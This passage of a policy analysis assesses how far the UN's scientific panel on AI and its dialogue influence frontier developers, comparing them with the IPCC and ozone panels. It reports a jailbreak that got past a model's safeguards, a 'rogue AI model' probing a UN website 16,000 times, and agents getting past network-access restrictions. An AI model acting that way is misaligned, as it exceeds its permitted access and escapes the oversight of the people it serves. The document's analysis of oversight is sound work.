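The vote is an unreliable measure of support for the Panel. Some Western governments would hesitate to support any Russian resolution while Russia is at war with Ukraine, and several opponents of this one had voted for the Panel's members in February. Russia also did not unite developing countries behind its text. The resolution received 79 votes in favour, so at least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not support it.

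This is an awkward start for Williams and Cha. Governments that agree on having a Panel and a Dialogue disagreed as soon as one of them, Russia, proposed wording about technology transfer, open-source AI and the concentration of power. The Co-Chairs could leave these subjects out of the common understandings, but developing countries care about them more than most others. They could also propose milder language, which would have the advantage of not coming from Russia. Mexico, which voted for the draft, asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies, and a text that stayed close to those mandates might attract both sides.

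Zambia abstained for a more practical reason, pointing out that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The Assembly usually settles the UN's budget for the coming year in the last days of December, so in early December governments could still increase the support available for both bodies in 2027. Travel for delegations from the poorest countries would cost very little compared with the sums on offer through Pax Silica.

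## What frontier developers respond to

So far, no change in a frontier developer's conduct can be traced to the Panel or the Dialogue. In 2025 and 2026, developers changed their conduct mainly when a government could shut them out of a market, when a law required it, or when an accident had made their usual practice hard to defend. They also made some changes voluntarily.

| Case | Who acted | What developers did | Main lever |
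|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | European Union | Most large ones signed a code of practice | Law |
| SB 53, in force January 2026 | California | Became legally bound to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Law |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | US President | Several gave or promised the government early access to models | Choice, under pressure |
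| Controls on Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew the model for 19 days and tightened its safeguards | Market access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US President and six companies | Promised audits and internal controls | Publicity |
| Outside assessors, October and November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let evaluators work inside the company | Choice |

### A request that failed and an order that worked

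On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software weaknesses. On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

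Capacity reported that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily. This makes Fable 5 the clearest case of cause and effect among the six, because the same company turned down a request, which is all the Panel and the Dialogue can make, but obeyed an order about the same models.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for official testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

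Anthropic did all this while disputing the technical case against the model. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. The company had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the power to close the market mattered more than the evidence.

Politics also played a part in the model's return. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that in late June the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve the return, and that two cabinet members had helped calm the dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Users got the model back on 1 July, the day the Panel published its first report.

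### Voluntary access to new models

Ten days before imposing the controls, the same administration had promised not to require licences for AI models. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Because these partners get the model before the public does, officials could see it well over a month before its public release. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

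Developers have had at least as much influence on this order as it has had on them. *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that the first draft provided for 90 days of access, companies pushed for 14, and the compromise was 30. The order was itself a response to a company's decision. No rule required Anthropic to hold back an earlier Mythos model, but it did so because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. It gave access only to selected partners, though it added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, PBS reported.

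Outsiders can't easily tell what the order has changed because the framework that implements it is secret. On 4 August, officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies, and planned to share the details only with companies that might take part (Fortune, 2026). The meeting was meant to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

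The order's effect on access may be modest, because several developers had already agreed to government testing. Tanner and colleagues note that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They add that it is unclear whether the order's access scheme will connect to that testing. Meta was slower to join, and in late June the White House was still pressing it to submit its models for review, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

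### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the end of September, after a meeting with Trump. They promised to set up controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give the staff responsible enough authority, undergo independent audits, and have a board-level committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

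The White House also collected voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023, but set up no way to check them. The new accord at least sets deadlines. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

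Of the developers' promises, the one on independent audits looks most like a response to the Panel. The companies signed little more than a week after the Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, and independent audits would address the Panel's complaint in July that developers largely test their own models. But in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball attributes the pressure for the accord partly to a run of AI cybersecurity incidents and to developers' calls to slow the pace of development, and doesn't mention the Panel. Many others had called for independent audits long before July, so the resemblance is too general to be evidence of the Panel's influence.

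### Laws in California, Europe and China

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, so the publication rule mainly requires them to keep doing so. The duty to report incidents to a public authority was a bigger change for them.

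SB 53 is also the best available example of a scientific assessment influencing developers. According to Tanner and colleagues, its reporting provisions draw on an expert report for California and on the International AI Safety Report. The legislators who used these reports could compel companies to act, which neither report could do on its own. The Panel's most realistic way to influence developers is probably also to supply a definition or a list of risks that a lawmaker needs. Developers could comply more easily if several governments used the same definition or list, and New York and California have already coordinated on what counts as an AI incident.

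The threat of lawsuits adds to the pressure from regulators. A class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share sale prospectus. If the plaintiffs win, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, even if no regulator asks them to.

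The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Because the code is voluntary, Meta's refusal gave it more freedom in how to comply, but it must still meet the Act's duties.

In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. The delay gives frontier developers that sell such systems more time, but leaves the duties for general-purpose models in place. One problem was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Tanner and colleagues list the approval of the first such standard among the summer's achievements. The delay shows that even a binding law may affect developers later than lawmakers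 intended.

Chinese developers also have to follow binding rules. Since September 2025, for example, they have had to label AI-generated content, and DeepSeek announced its labels on the day the rules took effect. Participants in the Brookings discussion said the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. That would be a second case of lawmakers adopting a scientific assessment, though the claim is based on anonymous remarks. The participants also said Chinese companies were becoming less open and releasing models in stages, which they attributed to commercial pressure. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they had evidence of human-level AI.

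### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders much closer access than SB 53 requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. About a month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

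No law required these arrangements, but both companies had strong reasons to make them. They had just promised independent audits in the White House accord. OpenAI also faced the lawsuit and a New York Times report that it had ignored its own staff's security warnings months before the breach. Anthropic was preparing to go public. The Panel's July warning also supported such arrangements, but these pressures are enough to explain the decisions without it.

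The December deadline for hiring an auditor may therefore change little at Anthropic and OpenAI if their evaluators qualify. It is a better test for Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which would have more to do to meet it.

### Developers' dealings with the UN

Frontier developers' contact with the UN in 2026 was friendly and committed them to very little. Infosys, which is not a frontier developer, was the only company on the opening panel of the Dialogue's safety discussion in Geneva. According to the UN transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the discussion, called for stronger disclosure from private AI developers. Companies would face no consequences for ignoring her call. She also announced a public platform where organisations could report their progress on responsible AI.

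Executives from Anthropic, Google and other large AI companies joined the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's President Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the ITU launched the roughly 44-member body on 2 July, four days before the Dialogue opened. Its members also include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon. The commission focuses on internet access, so executives who join gain contact with heads of state without having to discuss their companies' models. The commission has no formal role in the Dialogue or the Panel.

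OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days after the Panel's brief. He said that decisions about powerful AI could not be left to technology companies alone, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). The statement was welcome, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to share anything or accept anyone's decision.

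Within days, UNCTAD disclosed that the UN itself had been a target. OpenAI had notified the agency that a "rogue AI model" had targeted its statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. UNCTAD said the model had not obtained confidential information or disrupted the service, and called for mandatory reporting of such incidents. OpenAI acted responsibly by notifying UNCTAD, but notifying the affected organisation does not give a scientific body the data it needs to look for patterns across many incidents.

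None of the main developers appears to have commented publicly on the Panel's July report, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to the September brief. Their silence is weak evidence of indifference, since a company may discuss a report in private, and OpenAI had already published its own account of the breach. But a developer that felt threatened by the brief, or hoped to gain from it, would have had reason to respond.

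When developers do discuss international rules, they tend to start with the governments and companies they already deal with, not the UN. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic has called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In its post on Fable 5, the company said it hoped its work with the US government and other companies could become "a template for effective global coordination". OpenAI responded to the June executive order by calling for safety frameworks to develop through "democratic institutions". Both companies' positions still leave room for the UN.

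### What the Panel would need from companies

The Panel's reports would be much more useful to governments if it could see three kinds of information that companies mostly keep to themselves.

| Information | What the Panel could learn | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test results | Whether the results a company publishes are typical | The company, its chosen evaluators and some government testers |
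| Incidents and near misses | How often agents break rules, and whether the causes are similar | The company, organisations it notifies and, for serious cases, California |
| Usage data | Who relies on AI, for what, and where it causes harm | The company, apart from the studies it publishes |

No developer is known to have given the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI any such information that the developer hadn't already made public. The Panel's September brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Some Panel members work for large technology companies, but that doesn't entitle them to pass on their employers' secrets.

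A company would have legitimate reasons to refuse to share confidential data with the Panel. A detailed record of how a model attacks computer networks could help criminals or a rival. The US executive order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The Panel has published no comparable rules, and its 40 members work in many countries with support from UN officials. Before it can expect to receive confidential data, the Panel needs to establish who could open a file, where the UN would store it and what would happen after a leak.

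Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers manage risk beyond their published safety documents. They suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. The Panel could do useful work without raw data if it sent every large developer the same short list of questions. It might ask how many times in the past year an agent got past a restriction on its network access, and how long the company took to notice. It could then publish the answers and name the companies that declined to reply. This would put some public pressure on developers without requiring the Panel to recommend any policy.

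The Panel can also get information without the developers' help. UNCTAD, which is also part of the UN, may still have server records of the 16,000 attempts on its website. From 2027, SB 53 requires California to publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents developers have reported. If the first summary comes out early that year, the Panel could use it in its May report.

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are another possible source for the Panel, though the companies still control part of what these evaluators publish. In a November 2026 assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.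 Without that evidence, the Panel can cite METR's estimate but cannot check it.

### How long a fair test would take

Developers can react within days when they have to, as Anthropic did in June. A developer alarmed by the September brief could have made a public promise or added a safeguard by December. The lack of any visible response is modest evidence that the Panel has little direct influence on companies.

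Influence through legislation takes longer. The full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and its duties began in January 2026, less than a year after the report, but California's legislators had been working on frontier AI since at least 2024. The EU took more than four years to go from the first proposal for its AI Act to duties for general-purpose models. A law that used the Panel's July 2026 report could bind developers as early as mid-2027, but might easily take until 2030.

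The end of 2027 would be a reasonable time for a first judgement, because by then the Panel will have published its first full annual report and governments will have begun reviewing the Global Digital Compact. A firmer judgement should wait until the members' terms end in February 2029, when legislators and companies will have had time to act on the first two or three reports.

The internal standards that six companies have promised by 31 January 2027 offer an earlier and more specific test of the Panel's influence. If a company adopted the Panel's definition of loss of control in its standards, that would be uptake. If it later held back a model because an agent failed an evaluation based on that definition, the Panel could reasonably claim to have helped change the company's conduct.

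## How earlier scientific panels compare

California's legislators were already writing a law when they drew on a scientific assessment of AI. Earlier panels on other subjects also had the most effect when people in power were ready to use their findings. The experts who assess damage to the ozone layer, for example, report to governments that must review binding limits on chemicals, but the UN Panel does not report to anyone with a similar duty.

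Four other bodies do similar work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science since 1988. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, covers the loss of species and habitats. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, has expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The International AI Safety Report reviews the risks of the most capable AI roughly every year. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN Panel.

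| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | Length of cycle | Staff and money | Link to a treaty or decision-making body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Its members | One year, plus briefs | Unpaid members, 21 named secretariat staff, donors; no published budget | Presents to the Dialogue; no treaty |
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; working-group leaders select them | Governments, line by line for the summary | Usually five to seven years | Volunteer authors and a secretariat; spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement |
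| IPBES | Governments and other organisations nominate; a 25-member expert panel selects | Governments, for the summary | About three years | Volunteer authors, a secretariat and a trust fund | UN biodiversity convention uses its work |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Treaty members appoint co-chairs, who assemble the authors | The experts | Four years; the technology panel also reports yearly | Mostly volunteers, with help from the UN's Ozone Secretariat | Treaty members must use assessments to review their limits |
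| International AI Safety Report | The UK chose the Chair; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The Chair | About one year | 14 named secretariat staff at a UK government institute and Mila | None; presented at AI summits |

The IPCC is cheap to run but short of money. The IPCC (2026) received only 3.8 million francs in contributions in 2025, little more than half what it spent. If contributions stay at that level and spending follows its plans, its reserves will run out by the end of 2028. The loss of American funding left a gap of about $2 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Five or six countries could fill it by giving less than half a million dollars each. The UN Panel also relies partly on donations, and the IPCC's troubles suggest that such income is not secure even for a body with a long record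 and a Nobel Peace Prize.

### What governments gain by approving a summary

IPCC authors write long reports, and governments negotiate the wording of a short summary for policymakers. Experts review the first draft of the report, then experts and governments review the second. At the final session, delegates discuss the summary line by line with the scientists who drafted it until they agree (IPCC, 2024). The scientists are there to make sure that no change contradicts the full report. Governments then accept its chapters as a balanced account without editing each line.

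This gives governments a chance to soften findings they dislike. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, based on notes by the only outlet allowed to observe, describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary's message. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in its workshop thought the IPCC had tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Governments may not be the only cause, since scientists can also be cautious about alarming results.

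In return, governments find it harder to disown the findings. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) studied how the summaries change and argue that the process gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the findings. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so they knew the process well but also had some stake in its reputation.

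In July, the UN Panel found that AI safety assurance largely depends on developers' goodwill. If the Panel had needed governments to approve that sentence, the American delegation might have insisted on "in some cases". A Kenyan negotiator could then have quoted the weaker sentence to the United States as something it had accepted. Without government approval, the negotiator can quote the stronger sentence, but the United States can reply that it never agreed to it.

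Government approval adds less time than the length of the IPCC's cycles suggests. The first cycle took only 21 months, from November 1988 to August 1990, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports. That included a three-day meeting where delegates from 35 countries discussed the first climate science summary. The sixth lasted almost seven and a half years, partly because of the pandemic and an unusually large number of reports. Most of that time was spent writing and reviewing drafts.

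Governments cause longer delays when they disagree about the schedule. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have no timetable for its three main reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed to agree for the sixth time at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Many countries want all three reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to be finished after that review. They say developing countries need more time to contribute and review drafts. Kari de Pryck, a researcher at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate.

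In early December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, said its work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". No group of governments can hold up the UN Panel's reports in this way.

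Governments can also withdraw support after approving a report. American delegates approved the 2023 summary, but the United States has since stopped funding the IPCC. Governments can also reject an assessment from the start. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008. It criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*). The UN Panel could face a similar rejection from a government whose companies it criticises, and an approval step would not necessarily prevent it.

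While states were designing the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, as a compromise, a council of governments that could amend the report by a two-thirds majority and add dissenting footnotes. No single government could have blocked a finding, but a large majority could have rewritten one. The Assembly did not adopt the idea. This was probably the right choice for an annual report on a fast-moving technology, though it means the Panel must win governments over after publication.

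### How ozone assessments led to binding limits

The Montreal Protocol's panels have influenced conduct more directly than the IPCC has, although governments do not approve their texts. The treaty requires its members to review their limits on chemicals at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review.

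Members can then tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. This "adjustment" binds all members without new ratification. The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1989, the first assessments confirmed that these chemicals were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A year later, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. After a second round of assessments found ozone losses well outside the polar regions, they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer to comply.

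The timing is consistent with the assessments having influenced the limits, but does not prove it. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a round-by-round history of the negotiations, Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the technology panel, in which industry engineers helped determine where substitutes would work and how soon. But a history of one treaty cannot show what governments would have done without the panels. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes and could profit from a ban on the old products. The assessments most likely helped governments act sooner and choose dates that industry could meet.

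A panel can have similar influence without a treaty that requires governments to use its work. The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, one of the models for the UN Panel, also reports to the General Assembly. Governments supply it with data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets radiation safety standards, uses the committee's findings. Velasco and colleagues credit the committee with shaping such standards for nearly seventy years. But the committee has an easier job than a panel on AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee does not assess the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

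Both cases suggest that a scientific panel needs someone to act on its findings more than it needs governments to approve its text. The closest equivalent for the UN Panel would be a regulator or legislature that had promised to review its rules after each annual report. No government is known to have made such a promise.

### How far the IPCC changed national policy

The IPCC's effect on negotiations is easier to see than its effect on national policy. Its fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, informed the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. During the Agreement's first review of progress, which ended in 2023, IPCC authors took part in workshops and challenged some countries' arguments. Bill Hare, head of the research organisation Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that this made it hard to deny how far national pledges fell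 short.

Velasco and colleagues go further and write that the IPCC "fundamentally transformed global climate governance". Their policy brief compares the designs of several panels but doesn't assess what governments would have done without the IPCC. Lucia Velasco headed AI policy at the UN digital office, which now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, so she had an interest in the success of such bodies.

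Evidence that the IPCC changed national policy comes mainly from individual cases. One of the clearest is the UK's net-zero target. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, ministers asked the UK's official climate adviser, an independent committee with a legal duty to advise on targets, to reconsider the country's long-term target. The committee recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. The report clearly prompted the request, but large climate protests and the Paris Agreement also pushed ministers in that direction. It also helped that the UK already had a body that could turn the global finding into a national target.

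Other experts are more cautious about what IPCC reports can do. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that publishing the next reports sooner would put more pressure on governments but would not change their "fundamental calculations of interest". De Pryck similarly regards the 2028 review as a political process with scientific input. These are informed opinions, but they fit the record. Governments have accepted the IPCC's findings for decades and still made pledges that fall well short of their own goal.

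Of the three kinds of influence, the IPCC has had enormous uptake and has probably shaped the commitments in the Paris Agreement, but it is harder to credit it with changing conduct, except in cases like the British one. This record is more modest than advocates of an "IPCC for AI" sometimes suggest, and the UN Panel has fewer advantages than the IPCC.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

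Climate scientists can use public measurements, many of them from weather stations and satellites, and oil companies cannot prevent anyone from taking these measurements. Evidence about the most capable AI systems comes largely from the companies that build them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) suggests that trusted intermediaries could collect company data and combine or anonymise it before sharing it with scientists. National AI safety institutes could do this, though companies would still need a reason to give them accurate data.

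The ozone technology panel got around a similar problem by including people from industry, which worked partly because companies could earn money from substitutes. A frontier developer has no comparable substitute to sell, and it may lose customers if its model is found to be unsafe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The UN Panel's industry members cannot contribute what the ozone engineers did unless their employers also see a benefit.

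AI evidence also becomes outdated much faster. A seven-year-old finding about how carbon dioxide warms the planet is usually still sound, whereas the benchmark scores in the UN Panel's July report were out of date by December. A yearly cycle reduces the problem but leaves less time for review. Authors have to use research that has not been peer reviewed, because waiting would make their report even more dated. The UN Panel can reduce the effect by focusing on findings that last longer, such as who controls safety tests or what makes an AI tutor useful in a school.

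Experts also disagree most about extreme risks, a point made in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes building agreement through one of the main AI research conferences. Climate scientists also disagree, but they share physical measurements and models that they can test against past temperatures. Nobody has a record of past losses of control over highly capable AI from which to estimate the chance of a disaster. A panel that seeks consensus will therefore find it hardest to give useful guidance on extreme risks, where governments most want it.

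The IPCC also began without a treaty, so the UN Panel's lack of one is a less decisive difference than it first appears. The IPCC completed its first assessment in August 1990, the General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and states had a climate convention by 1992. A scientific panel can therefore help to create a treaty. But governments were already moving towards climate talks in 1990. On AI, the only text they have to negotiate after the UN Panel's next report is the non-binding set of common understandings, and the United States rejects global AI governance altogether.

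AI is closer to ozone than to climate in that a small number of companies build the most capable models, just as a small number made most of the world's CFCs. Climate policy has to reach almost everyone, because billions of people burn fossil fuels. A few governments could regulate frontier AI developers much more easily, if they agreed to. The UN Panel could help them by identifying tests that work and estimating how long companies would need to introduce them, much as the ozone technology panel did for CFC substitutes. Regulators could use findings this precise, and the Panel would not have to recommend a law.

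### Two AI assessments with the same chair

Governments have already tried one other way of assessing AI. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, but the independent writers had full discretion over the text and Bengio had final responsibility. The published list of countries that nominated experts includes China but not the United States.

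Both assessments review existing research, avoid recommending specific policies and describe the evidence dilemma that governments face. Participants in the Brookings discussion told Tanner and colleagues that both also cover disruption to jobs, biological risks and threats to personal autonomy. The two share a leader and many of the same sources, and the computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf is both a UN Panel member and a senior adviser to the Safety Report. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

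The two reports still differ in coverage. The 2026 Safety Report has about 150 pages before its references, compared with 58 pages in the whole UN report, and deals only with general-purpose AI. It dropped environmental damage, bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel. It goes into much more detail on tests, safeguards and open-weight models, and uses new forecasting research to set out scenarios for AI's progress to 2030. The UN report covers AI in schools, farms and hospitals, as well as its effects on culture and democracy. The Safety Report would be more useful to a regulator writing rules for frontier developers, and the UN report to an education minister.

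Frontier developers are also more closely involved in the Safety Report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, though its writers decided which comments to accept. Reviewing lets the companies point out mistakes and means some of their staff have read the text closely. It also lets them argue for milder wording, and readers cannot see whether they succeeded.

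Lawmakers in California have drawn on the Safety Report, and the Brookings participants say lawmakers in China have too. The UN Panel has no comparable case so far, but its first report came out almost eighteen months after the first Safety Report.

The main case for having two assessments comes from Pouget and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to every government. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC, while independent scientists outside the UN wrote a yearly report on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining much legitimacy from governments.

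The Assembly chose roughly the design they had warned about, so the UN Panel competes with the Safety Report on speed but lacks the political agreement that was supposed to distinguish a UN report. This weakens the original argument for a second assessment. The UN Panel has wider membership and a formal place in UN meetings, but it could keep both while using the Safety Report's technical work.

A merger would also save time and money. Bengio and some other experts would no longer have to prepare two reports, and governments could not choose whichever report suited them better. Pouget and colleagues themselves wrote that if only one process were possible, a UN-led one would probably be the most viable.

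A large advantage of keeping the assessments separate is that governments would probably still have one if the other ended for political reasons. The Assembly could end the UN Panel's mandate at its coming review, and the Safety Report depends on the British government, which could stop hosting it. Many researchers want the Safety Report to continue alongside UN work, according to the review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A strong independent report can also influence the UN without any formal link, as the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change did after 2006.

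Some duplication is better than relying on a single assessment that might be lost, at least until the Assembly has settled the Panel's future. The two teams could still divide the work better. Pouget and colleagues suggested a written agreement under which the UN would formally request the independent report as an input. The Panel could then rely on the Safety Report for much of the technical evidence and spend more time on jobs, public services and the needs of developing countries. It would still have to check that evidence and consult other sources, because states that had no part in the Safety Report might reject a UN assessment that merely repeated it.

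## Arguments over whether a forum open to all can move the few who build AI

Somebody still has to act on the science, even if the Panel and the Safety Report divide the scientific work well. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, thinks only a few AI firms and their home governments can slow the technology down, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Supporters of the UN process mostly accept this, but think other governments can still influence those few by using shared evidence, agreeing on a safety baseline, forming coalitions and keeping rivals in contact.

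### Evidence for governments without AI experts

The most modest claim is that a government with few specialists will make better decisions if a body it trusts has already sifted the evidence. Diplomats and experts took this view at a February 2026 meeting in New York, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). They wanted the Panel to explain risks and trade-offs and to set clear priorities, because policymakers have little use for exhaustive technical detail. Jihoon Cha, now a Co-Chair of the 2027 Dialogue, co-hosted the meeting.

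Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, give reasons to doubt that evidence is enough. They describe shortages of trained staff, computing power and internet access that leave many countries dependent on systems designed for other conditions. By July 2025, only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy. Even if the Panel tells an official that a certain kind of system often fails, the official still needs someone who can test the specific system on offer.

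Governments need the least outside help when buying AI, because they can set conditions for their own purchases. According to the United Nations transcript, Latvia told the Geneva meeting that AI uses several times more tokens in small languages. Developers often charge by the token, which is a piece of text, so a Latvian ministry could ask bidders to quote a price per finished letter in Latvian instead, and to provide test results in that language. If the results were poor, it could refuse to buy.

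This would change the ministry's conduct more than the developer's, since a frontier developer can easily afford to lose a contract in a language with two million speakers. The developer would have a better reason to meet the conditions if forty governments set the same ones. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the Dialogue to help governments with such practical tools, including procurement standards and rules on what developers must disclose about their models.

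### A safety baseline that nearly everyone accepts

A more ambitious hope is that a baseline backed by almost every country would be hard to reject. In Geneva, Leonardo Cervera Navas of the EU's data protection authority compared AI with civil aviation, which he said is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York. He wanted governments to agree on some basic safety and ethical rules for AI and apply them everywhere.

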